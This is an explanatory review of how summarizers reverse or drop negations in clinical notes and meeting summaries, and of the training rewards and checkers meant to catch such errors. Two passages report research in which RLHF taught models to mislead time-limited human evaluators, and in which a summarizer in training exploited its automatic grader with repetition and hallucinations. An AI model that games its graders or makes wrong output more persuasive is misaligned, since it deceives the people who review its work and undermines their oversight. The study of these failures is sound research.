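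Recent work on memory for AI agents has a similar problem. An agent that works for hours has to condense its own history, and a reversed note could mislead every later step. *SUMONE* (2026) hides blocks of the history, has a model rebuild them from the summary, and rewards the summarizer for the precision and recall of the result, minus a penalty for length. Unlike many faithfulness rewards, this one penalizes omissions. But if one fact in 20 comes back reversed in one block out of ten, the quality score falls by only about 0.01 out of 2. *MaxIM* (2026) deliberately gives consistency less weight than keeping enough information for the task. It also rewards success at the task, so a reversal that makes the agent fail during training lowers the reward.

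Roit and colleagues used a more direct reward in 2023. Their entailment model estimated the probability that the article entails the whole summary, and the total reward was in effect

R = (1 − α) ln P(entailed) + α ln(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)),

where y is the summary. The second term penalizes drift from the original summarizer, which keeps the model from collapsing into text that pleases the entailment model and nobody else. With α = 0.1, a T5 model changed as follows on XSum:

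| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entailment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward model | 64% | 95% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27% | 57% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 69% | 75% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 |

People also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering the main point. The gap between 95% and 57% calls for caution, because the model that produced the figures in the first row also supplied the reward, and training had taught the summarizer to satisfy that model in particular. However, the raters were strict and answered "no" for any slight deviation.

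An entailment reward also doesn't penalize omissions, which is a weakness for medical notes. "Patient has high blood pressure" follows from the transcript whether or not the note mentions that the patient denied chest pain. A model with low confidence about a denial can therefore avoid losing reward by leaving it out. Training with this reward could turn some inversions into omissions, which would look like pure improvement to anyone counting only false statements.

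### Planted errors

The idea of training a summarizer against corrupted copies is older than DPO. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, used contrastive learning, in which a model learns internal representations that place faithful summaries close together and unfaithful ones further away. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. The researchers take a reference summary and make a second faithful version by translating it into German and back.
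2. They make unfaithful versions by swapping a name for another of the same type, by having a language model refill names or relations, or by continuing the summary from a prefix. In one example, an owl found "emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found "dead in London". They also use the summarizer's own low-confidence outputs.
3. The model represents each summary as a vector, and the loss is low if the faithful vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the unfaithful ones.
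4. The researchers add this loss to the ordinary next-token loss.

Cao and Wang report that CLIFF makes fewer errors than ordinary training. But in a later human comparison by Roit and colleagues, 28% of CLIFF's summaries were fully supported, against 38% for a model of similar size trained with the entailment reward.

The errors CLIFF uses in training don't include planted negations, so they give a model no direct practice with a lost "don't". Swapping one person's name for another's does produce role reversals, such as attributing Nadia's objection to Omar, so this kind of training might help with some misattributions.

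A program can create such practice by deleting or inserting a "not" in a faithful summary, but results with other planted errors suggest that this training may not help with real summaries. Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, tested an earlier correction program trained on rule-made errors in names, numbers, dates and pronouns. On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it lowered the score on FactCC, the early consistency checker, from 76 to 50. Their own corrector, trained on more natural errors written by a language model, left the score almost unchanged at 75.

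Planted negations can also teach the model to write "not" more often regardless of the source, because doing so can reduce its loss if the rejected copy always lacks a "not". The training set therefore needs as many pairs in which the rejected summary gained a negation as pairs in which it lost one. It also needs reversals that involve no negating word, such as "approved" for "rejected". No published experiment seems to have trained a summarizer on pairs like these and then counted its reversals on new documents.

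### A reward that can't see the "not"

A summarizer can learn about polarity only if its reward depends on polarity. With the entailment reward, a good checker might give a faithful summary a probability of 0.95 and its reversed copy 0.05, so the rewards would differ by ln 0.95 − ln 0.05, or 2.94. A checker that is barely sensitive to negation might give 0.95 and 0.90, and the rewards would then differ by only 0.05. That makes the penalty for a reversal about a fiftieth as large, and a small gain in some other quality could easily outweigh it. If the checker also tends to favor whatever is usually true, it could score the reversed copy higher when a patient's answer is unusual, and training would then reinforce the reversal.

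Combining measures doesn't necessarily make polarity labels more reliable. One of the two measures Ye and colleagues used compares sentence vectors, and similar measures responded weakly to clinical errors in the test with two ophthalmologists. Suppose an entailment measure picks the right summary in 90% of pairs that differ only in polarity, and a similarity measure chooses at random. They agree on half the pairs, and 90% of those labels are right. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree therefore discards half the data without making the remaining labels more reliable. This filter did improve most results in the experiment, but those results cover errors of every kind.

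Developers can test for this before they train anything, by giving the reward model minimal pairs and measuring how far apart it scores them.

### Training for approval

Raters' overall preferences are a risky guide to faithfulness. Suppose raters choose the better-written of two summaries unless they notice a reversal, and they notice one in three, roughly the share of flawed drafts that physicians caught in the message study. If the better-written summary contains the reversal, it wins two-thirds of the labels. Even if both are equally well written and raters who miss the error choose at random, the reversed summary wins a third. The problem would be worse if labels follow a summary's average quality, as *Averaging Bias* suggests many do.

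Ye and colleagues found that RLHF lowered AlignScore for all three models, but GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, chose the RLHF summaries over the more faithful ones in 57–61% of cases, mostly because they contained more detail. This shows only that a language model judging overall quality can choose the less faithful text. The harm from RLHF also isn't consistent, since GPT-J improved slightly on a second measure. Roit and colleagues found that an RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts were entailed by the posts about as often as those of their own fine-tuned model (94.6% and 94.1%), though the two were different models.

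A worse possibility is that training makes wrong output more convincing. Wen and others tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long passages and programming tasks. Evaluators working under a time limit approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, including more of the wrong ones, but the answers weren't correct more often. The experiment didn't involve summaries, but a person who approves a summary without rereading the source is in much the same position, and a reversed sentence doesn't have to become much more convincing for them to accept it.

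Models can exploit automatic graders in the same way. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model in training began to produce repeated phrases and hallucinations that its teacher model scored highly. The researchers added a round of DPO in which GPT-4.1 chose between summaries, and they report fewer hallucinations afterwards. A new judge can easily spot repetition, but it would miss a fluent reversal of meaning unless it compared the summary with the source more carefully than the first judge did.

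### Emotion that disappears

Preference training can also weaken a position without reversing it. For *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They report that the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores was 30–40% lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 25–30% lower after DPO. The RLHF model might give a neutral statement of fact where the supervised model might write "deeply concerning". Three annotators who rated 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

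Sentiment variance can't detect an inversion, because it would stay the same if every summary's sentiment score flipped sign. The finding is therefore about flattening, such as a browser's summary that is calmer than the angry article it covers. Enough flattening can still remove a position, as when "Nadia is furious about the launch date" becomes "Nadia discussed the launch date".

The suppression of emotional words is better established than its cause. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute about 82% of it to the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. But in their table, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 100%, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effect, not the penalty's share of all suppression. The same group's *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026) does compare the parts with each other and attributes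 62% to the penalty.

Both papers also report that a stronger penalty makes summaries more neutral. This is odd, because the penalty pulls the model back toward the fine-tuned version, whose summaries were more emotional. In the first paper, the fine-tuned model's sentiment variance was 0.210. Quadrupling the penalty should have moved the RLHF model closer to that value, but its variance fell from 0.184 to 0.073.

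## Checking a summary against its source

Even a well-trained summarizer will sometimes reverse a statement, so developers can add a check after it has written the summary. Suppose a patient takes ibuprofen for knee pain. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, and black stools are a warning sign, so the doctor asks about them. The patient says, "I don't think I've had black stools since I started the ibuprofen." The draft note reads, "Takes ibuprofen for knee pain and has had black stools." Four kinds of check could catch this error, but each can also miss it.

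### Splitting the note into claims

A program first divides the sentence into claims: the patient takes ibuprofen, takes it for knee pain, and has had black stools. An entailment model or LLM judge then compares each claim with the transcript. The first two match, but the third contradicts what the patient said. Without the split, the checker would give a single verdict on a sentence that is mostly right.

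*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) divides sentences further, into short question-answer pairs. One news summary stated that a man had died of measles, while the article left the cause of death open. The method produces "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? From measles", which it doesn't. Crowd workers judged 3,098 such pairs. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs but not others.

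Small units also helped people notice errors. The workers found unsupported pairs in 10 of 74 news summaries that earlier annotators had passed as faithful. The researchers reviewed those 10 and agreed with the workers about seven. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the pairs was 76–82%, depending on the kind of text. The labels don't separate contradictions from statements that merely lack support, so there is no figure for reversals.

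Splitting can introduce its own errors, particularly with denials. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a language model split a sentence in which a list of tests "showed no evidence of" a list of conditions. One resulting claim was that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart scan can't detect. A program that mishandles a list such as "no fever, cough or chest pain" could likewise make a correct note look wrong.

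### Asking both texts the same question

A model can instead answer "Has the patient had black stools since starting ibuprofen?" twice, once from the note alone and once from the transcript alone. It should answer yes from the note and no from the transcript, and the program flags the difference. The false sentence in the note can't influence the second answer because the model's input then contains only the transcript and the question.

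The question can contain the error, though. "When did the black stools start?" assumes there were some. Cattan and colleagues found this problem with an older method, which generated a question about the inquest into the death of "a man who died of measles". A yes-or-no question avoids the problem if it is worded positively, but "Does the patient deny black stools?" adds a negation that the model may overlook.

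Questions generated from the note can't reveal a denial that the note leaves out. To catch these omissions, the program must also generate questions from the transcript and flag any that the note doesn't answer. LLM judges that start from the note have the same gap. The checking prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Fox and colleagues, explicitly includes polarity inversion ("patient denied X, note asserts X"). But it instructs the model to go through content in the note that differs from the transcript, which does little to direct the model to missing denials.

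Asking the same question several times can reduce random errors, but not consistent misreadings. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) uses a majority vote to decide whether a transcript supports a claim from a clinician's note. Each yes-or-no vote is based on the whole transcript.

### Requiring a quotation

A third check requires the model to quote the transcript for each claim. Jiang and colleagues tried this at the loudest noise level in their stress test. Their original prompt already asked Qwen3-235B for exact quotations, but nothing enforced the rule. The new version has three steps:

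1. Qwen writes the note and attaches a quotation to each safety-related field. It can use a cleaned-up transcript for reasoning, but it has to quote from the raw one.
2. Qwen, in a second role, compares the draft with the raw transcript and removes anything unsupported.
3. A simple program searches the raw transcript for each quotation and discards any that isn't there word for word. If a high-stakes field has no quotation left, the program empties it.

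| Noise at 5 dB | Unsafe notes, before | Unsafe notes, after | New false warnings, before | New false warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background speech | 91.5% | 71.0% | 92.3% | 83.8% |
| Ambient noise | 40.4% | 33.5% | 66.2% | 51.8% |

With background speech, 193 of the 272 notes were unsafe, down from 249. With ambient noise, 91 were unsafe, down from 110. The drop with ambient noise could be due to chance if the two versions led to different verdicts on more than about 90 notes, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many verdicts differed. They tested all three steps together, so it isn't clear how much the quotation filter contributed. They also report no test on clean audio, where the filter might do more harm than good.

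The harm would come from empty fields, because leaving an allergy field empty prevents a false entry but also omits any real allergy. The number of new factual errors per additional word error hardly changed, and the transcripts were the same, so the notes must have contained about as many new errors as before. Jiang and colleagues' measure also counts missing facts as errors, so the filter may have removed nearly as many true facts as false ones. They conclude instead that it removed dangerous statements and left harmless ones alone.

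The filter can't restore a "not" that the speech recognizer has dropped. The note can then support a false claim with a word-for-word quote from the faulty transcript, as with the circular rash in the stress test. Splitting the note into claims or asking both texts the same question also misses the error, because the transcript matches the note.

A quotation can also mislead when the transcript is perfect. The patient said, "I don't think I've had black stools since I started the ibuprofen." A model that quotes only the words after "I don't think" passes the filter. If the patient had answered "No", the model could have quoted "black stools" from the doctor's question. A better filter would require the complete sentence and the question it answers, and then test whether the exchange entails the claim.

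Exact matching also causes false alarms. If the model changes "gonna" to "going to", the program discards the quotation and may empty a correct field.

### A critic and a reviser

The fourth check also corrects the errors it finds. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) described an early version in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, which used a small model, BART, trained only to correct summaries. They swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns in news summaries and trained BART to restore the originals, but they included no negation errors. BART restored 62% of the altered summaries exactly. It did much worse on 503 summaries written by other models, where it fixed 11 of the 62 faulty ones and introduced errors into 5 of the 441 correct ones, reducing the number of faulty summaries from 62 to 56.

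One article reported an attack that killed 147 people, 142 of them students, and left 19 in critical condition. In the summary, "147 people, including 142 students" were in critical condition. BART changed 147 to 19 but left "including 142 students" unchanged.

A general language model can explain what is wrong with a summary before anyone revises it. Kirstein and colleagues tested this on QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 meeting summaries, 31 of them free of errors. At least three graduate students checked each summary for nine types of error, including omissions, repetition, wrong references to people, and hallucination. GPT-4 Turbo then looked for the same errors. It missed an average of 30.0% of them when it searched for all nine types at once and explained its reasoning, but 3.4% when it searched for each type in a separate run. The false alarm rate stayed between 12% and 15% in every version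 of the test.

The paper puts the average accuracy of the best version at about 89%, although its nine published figures average 87%. Two of the nine types matter most for polarity inversions:

- On coreference errors, such as naming the wrong speaker, GPT-4 Turbo was right about 91.5% of summaries. Only 38 of the 200 had such an error, so always answering "no" would have scored 81%.
- Hallucinations include anything that misrepresents the transcript, so most other reversals belong here. Accuracy was 72.0%, the lowest of the nine, and always answering "yes" would have scored 62%. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 Turbo reported a hallucination in 14 of the 31 error-free summaries.

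In the second stage, another run of GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the faulty summaries using the critic's explanations. GPT-4 also ranked the results, and its rankings agreed with those of human annotators 92% of the time. The average rank, where lower is better, improved from 6.75 to 3.75, slightly ahead of the human-written summaries at 4.04. Summaries that GPT-4 Turbo revised using the transcript but no criticism averaged 4.82. The researchers don't report how many errors of each type remained after revision, so the gain may be mostly in completeness and style.

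In our example, the critic might write that the patient denied black stools, and the reviser would correct the sentence. But if the critic wrongly objects to a correctly reported denial, the reviser can reverse it. The best-ranked version carries this risk because the reviser saw only the summary and the criticism, so it couldn't detect a mistaken objection. Also giving the reviser the transcript worsened the average rank to 4.74, apparently because the summaries became repetitive and less detailed. Repeating the cycle up to ten times sometimes improved the summaries further, but in some rounds quality dropped sharply as new repetitions and hallucinations appeared.

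### How well checkers work on clinical text

VeriFact checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. For each claim, it searches the record for up to 50 relevant facts, and Llama 3.1 70B labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. To test it, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 claims and sentences about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each one. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences.

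The record supported most of these claims, so high overall agreement doesn't show that VeriFact finds the false ones. The clinicians often disagreed about errors. When at least one of the three chose "not supported", their average agreement was only 31–34%, about what one would expect if one clinician objected and the other two agreed with each other. That label also covers partly supported claims, so reversals were not counted separately. The labelled data are public, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so others could count the reversals.

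Finding the relevant facts in the record matters as much as judging the claim against them. When VeriFact retrieved five facts per claim, it agreed with the clinicians 72% of the time on whether the record supported the claim. With 50 facts, it agreed 89% of the time. If the search misses the sentence containing a denial, the judge can't consider it. VeriFact also treats the record as true. If an old note mentioned black stools from a previous illness, that note might seem to support our false claim.

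Checking by hand is slow. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need 73 minutes to check a note with 30 claims.

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained checkers to grade a whole text instead of single claims. Their method, MedVAL, needs no labels from doctors. GPT-4o writes a clean text and a corrupted one, with instructions on how serious the errors should be, from δ = 0 (none) to δ = 1 (dangerous). It then rates both texts on the same scale, as c for the clean text and k for the corrupted one. The score for the pair is

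M = 1 − [c² + (k − δ)² + (k − c − δ)²] / 6,

and the researchers train only on pairs with M ≥ 0.9. Suppose GPT-4o plants a dangerous reversal (δ = 1), then overlooks how serious it is and rates the text as low-risk (k = 0.33, c = 0). M is then 0.85, so the pair drops out. This removes faulty examples, but it also removes the reversals GPT-4o fails to recognize, which are the ones a new checker most needs to learn.

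Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs, including radiology summaries, visit notes and translations. The researchers had asked for errors in about three-quarters of them. This table shows the share of unsafe texts that some of the checkers passed and the share of acceptable texts that they flagged:

| Checker | Missed, before training | Missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
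|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.6% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 44.0% |

Training made GPT-4o and Qwen3 raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more unsafe texts. Llama went from passing almost everything to flagging nearly half of the acceptable texts. More than half of the test outputs were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary use. If only 5% of notes were unsafe, about one in four flags from the untrained GPT-4o would be correct.

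One of the paper's examples is a clear polarity inversion. A chest X-ray report found nothing "to suggest a pneumonia", but the summary said the findings suggested pneumonia. The physician gave the summary the highest risk grade, while an untrained checker rated it low-risk. The trained version corrected the grade, though the researchers chose their examples from cases where training had helped. The researchers have no separate category for polarity inversions.

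False alarms are a bigger problem when software acts on them automatically. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against the guidelines and rewrites those it rejects. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts, while only 32 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. But just 45–51% of the claims the checker rejected were wrong, so about half of the corrections it triggered were to sound claims. Two checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505).

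Fox and colleagues also found that the results depended on the checker when they audited three commercial scribes. Given the same strict instruction, one family of models found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and another in 54.8%.

A person therefore still has to look at the flags. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), for example, software compares each claim with the patient's record and a clinician reviews the verdicts.

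### Links to the transcript and the recording

An interface can make that review faster by showing the evidence beside each sentence. VeriFact displays the facts it retrieved and explains its verdict. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's intubation, but VeriFact showed nursing entries that listed a procedure as the reason. A doctor can compare the two in seconds without searching the record.

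No published trial seems to compare how many reversed statements clinicians catch with and without such links. A link could even make clinicians more likely to accept a reversed statement. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, wrong advice was more persuasive when it cited a source that seemed to support it. A link to the words "I've had black stools" could have the same effect, so the interface should show the doctor's question and the patient's full answer.

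A reviewer needs a link to the audio to discover that the recognizer dropped a "don't". If playing the relevant exchange takes ten seconds per sentence, checking a 29-sentence note takes almost five minutes, and checking 20 such notes takes more than an hour and a half. Few doctors would do that every day. An interface could instead select clips for the symptoms, allergies and refusals where a reversal would change the treatment, which might be five or six clips per note. It shouldn't select only sentences that conflict with the transcript, because if the transcript is missing a "don't", a note that repeats the error will match it.

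### Correcting speakers during a meeting

Participants can also correct an error while they still remember who said what. This is useful for speaker misattribution, since a summary that credits Nadia's objection to Omar will agree with a transcript that has the same labels. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* presents a system for this, which works as follows:

1. Each participant records a few seconds of speech at the start, so that the software can recognize their voice.
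2. After every ten utterances, GPT-4o shows a summary of who said what, averaging 38 words.
3. Anyone who notices a mistake says a wake word and a correction, such as "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."
4. A language model finds the passage and changes its label. If the clip is long enough, the software also keeps it as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

On 16 recorded meetings, the share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.1% to 10.4%. Splitting segments that mixed several speakers lowered it to 17.3% before any correction. Changing the labels that users complained about brought no further improvement (17.7%). Using the new voice samples without changing those labels lowered it to 12.6%, because the samples helped the software recognize people later in the meeting. Changing the labels and using the samples together lowered it to 10.4%.

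GPT-4o made the corrections in this test by comparing each summary with the true transcript. In a check on other meetings, 78.9% of its corrections were accurate. Real participants would have to remember the conversation while taking part in it, and they might make fewer or different corrections.

Three of the researchers tried a simpler version in discussions totaling 51 minutes. They made 13 corrections, and the software recognized the wake word for nine. The median correction took 18.5 seconds, and all the corrections together took 7.8% of the discussion time. That may be acceptable in a meeting where a wrong name could damage someone's reputation, but people would probably find it tiresome in a routine one. The system also corrects only errors about who spoke. If the transcript omits the "not" from Nadia's objection, she can see the mistake in the summary but can't fix it.
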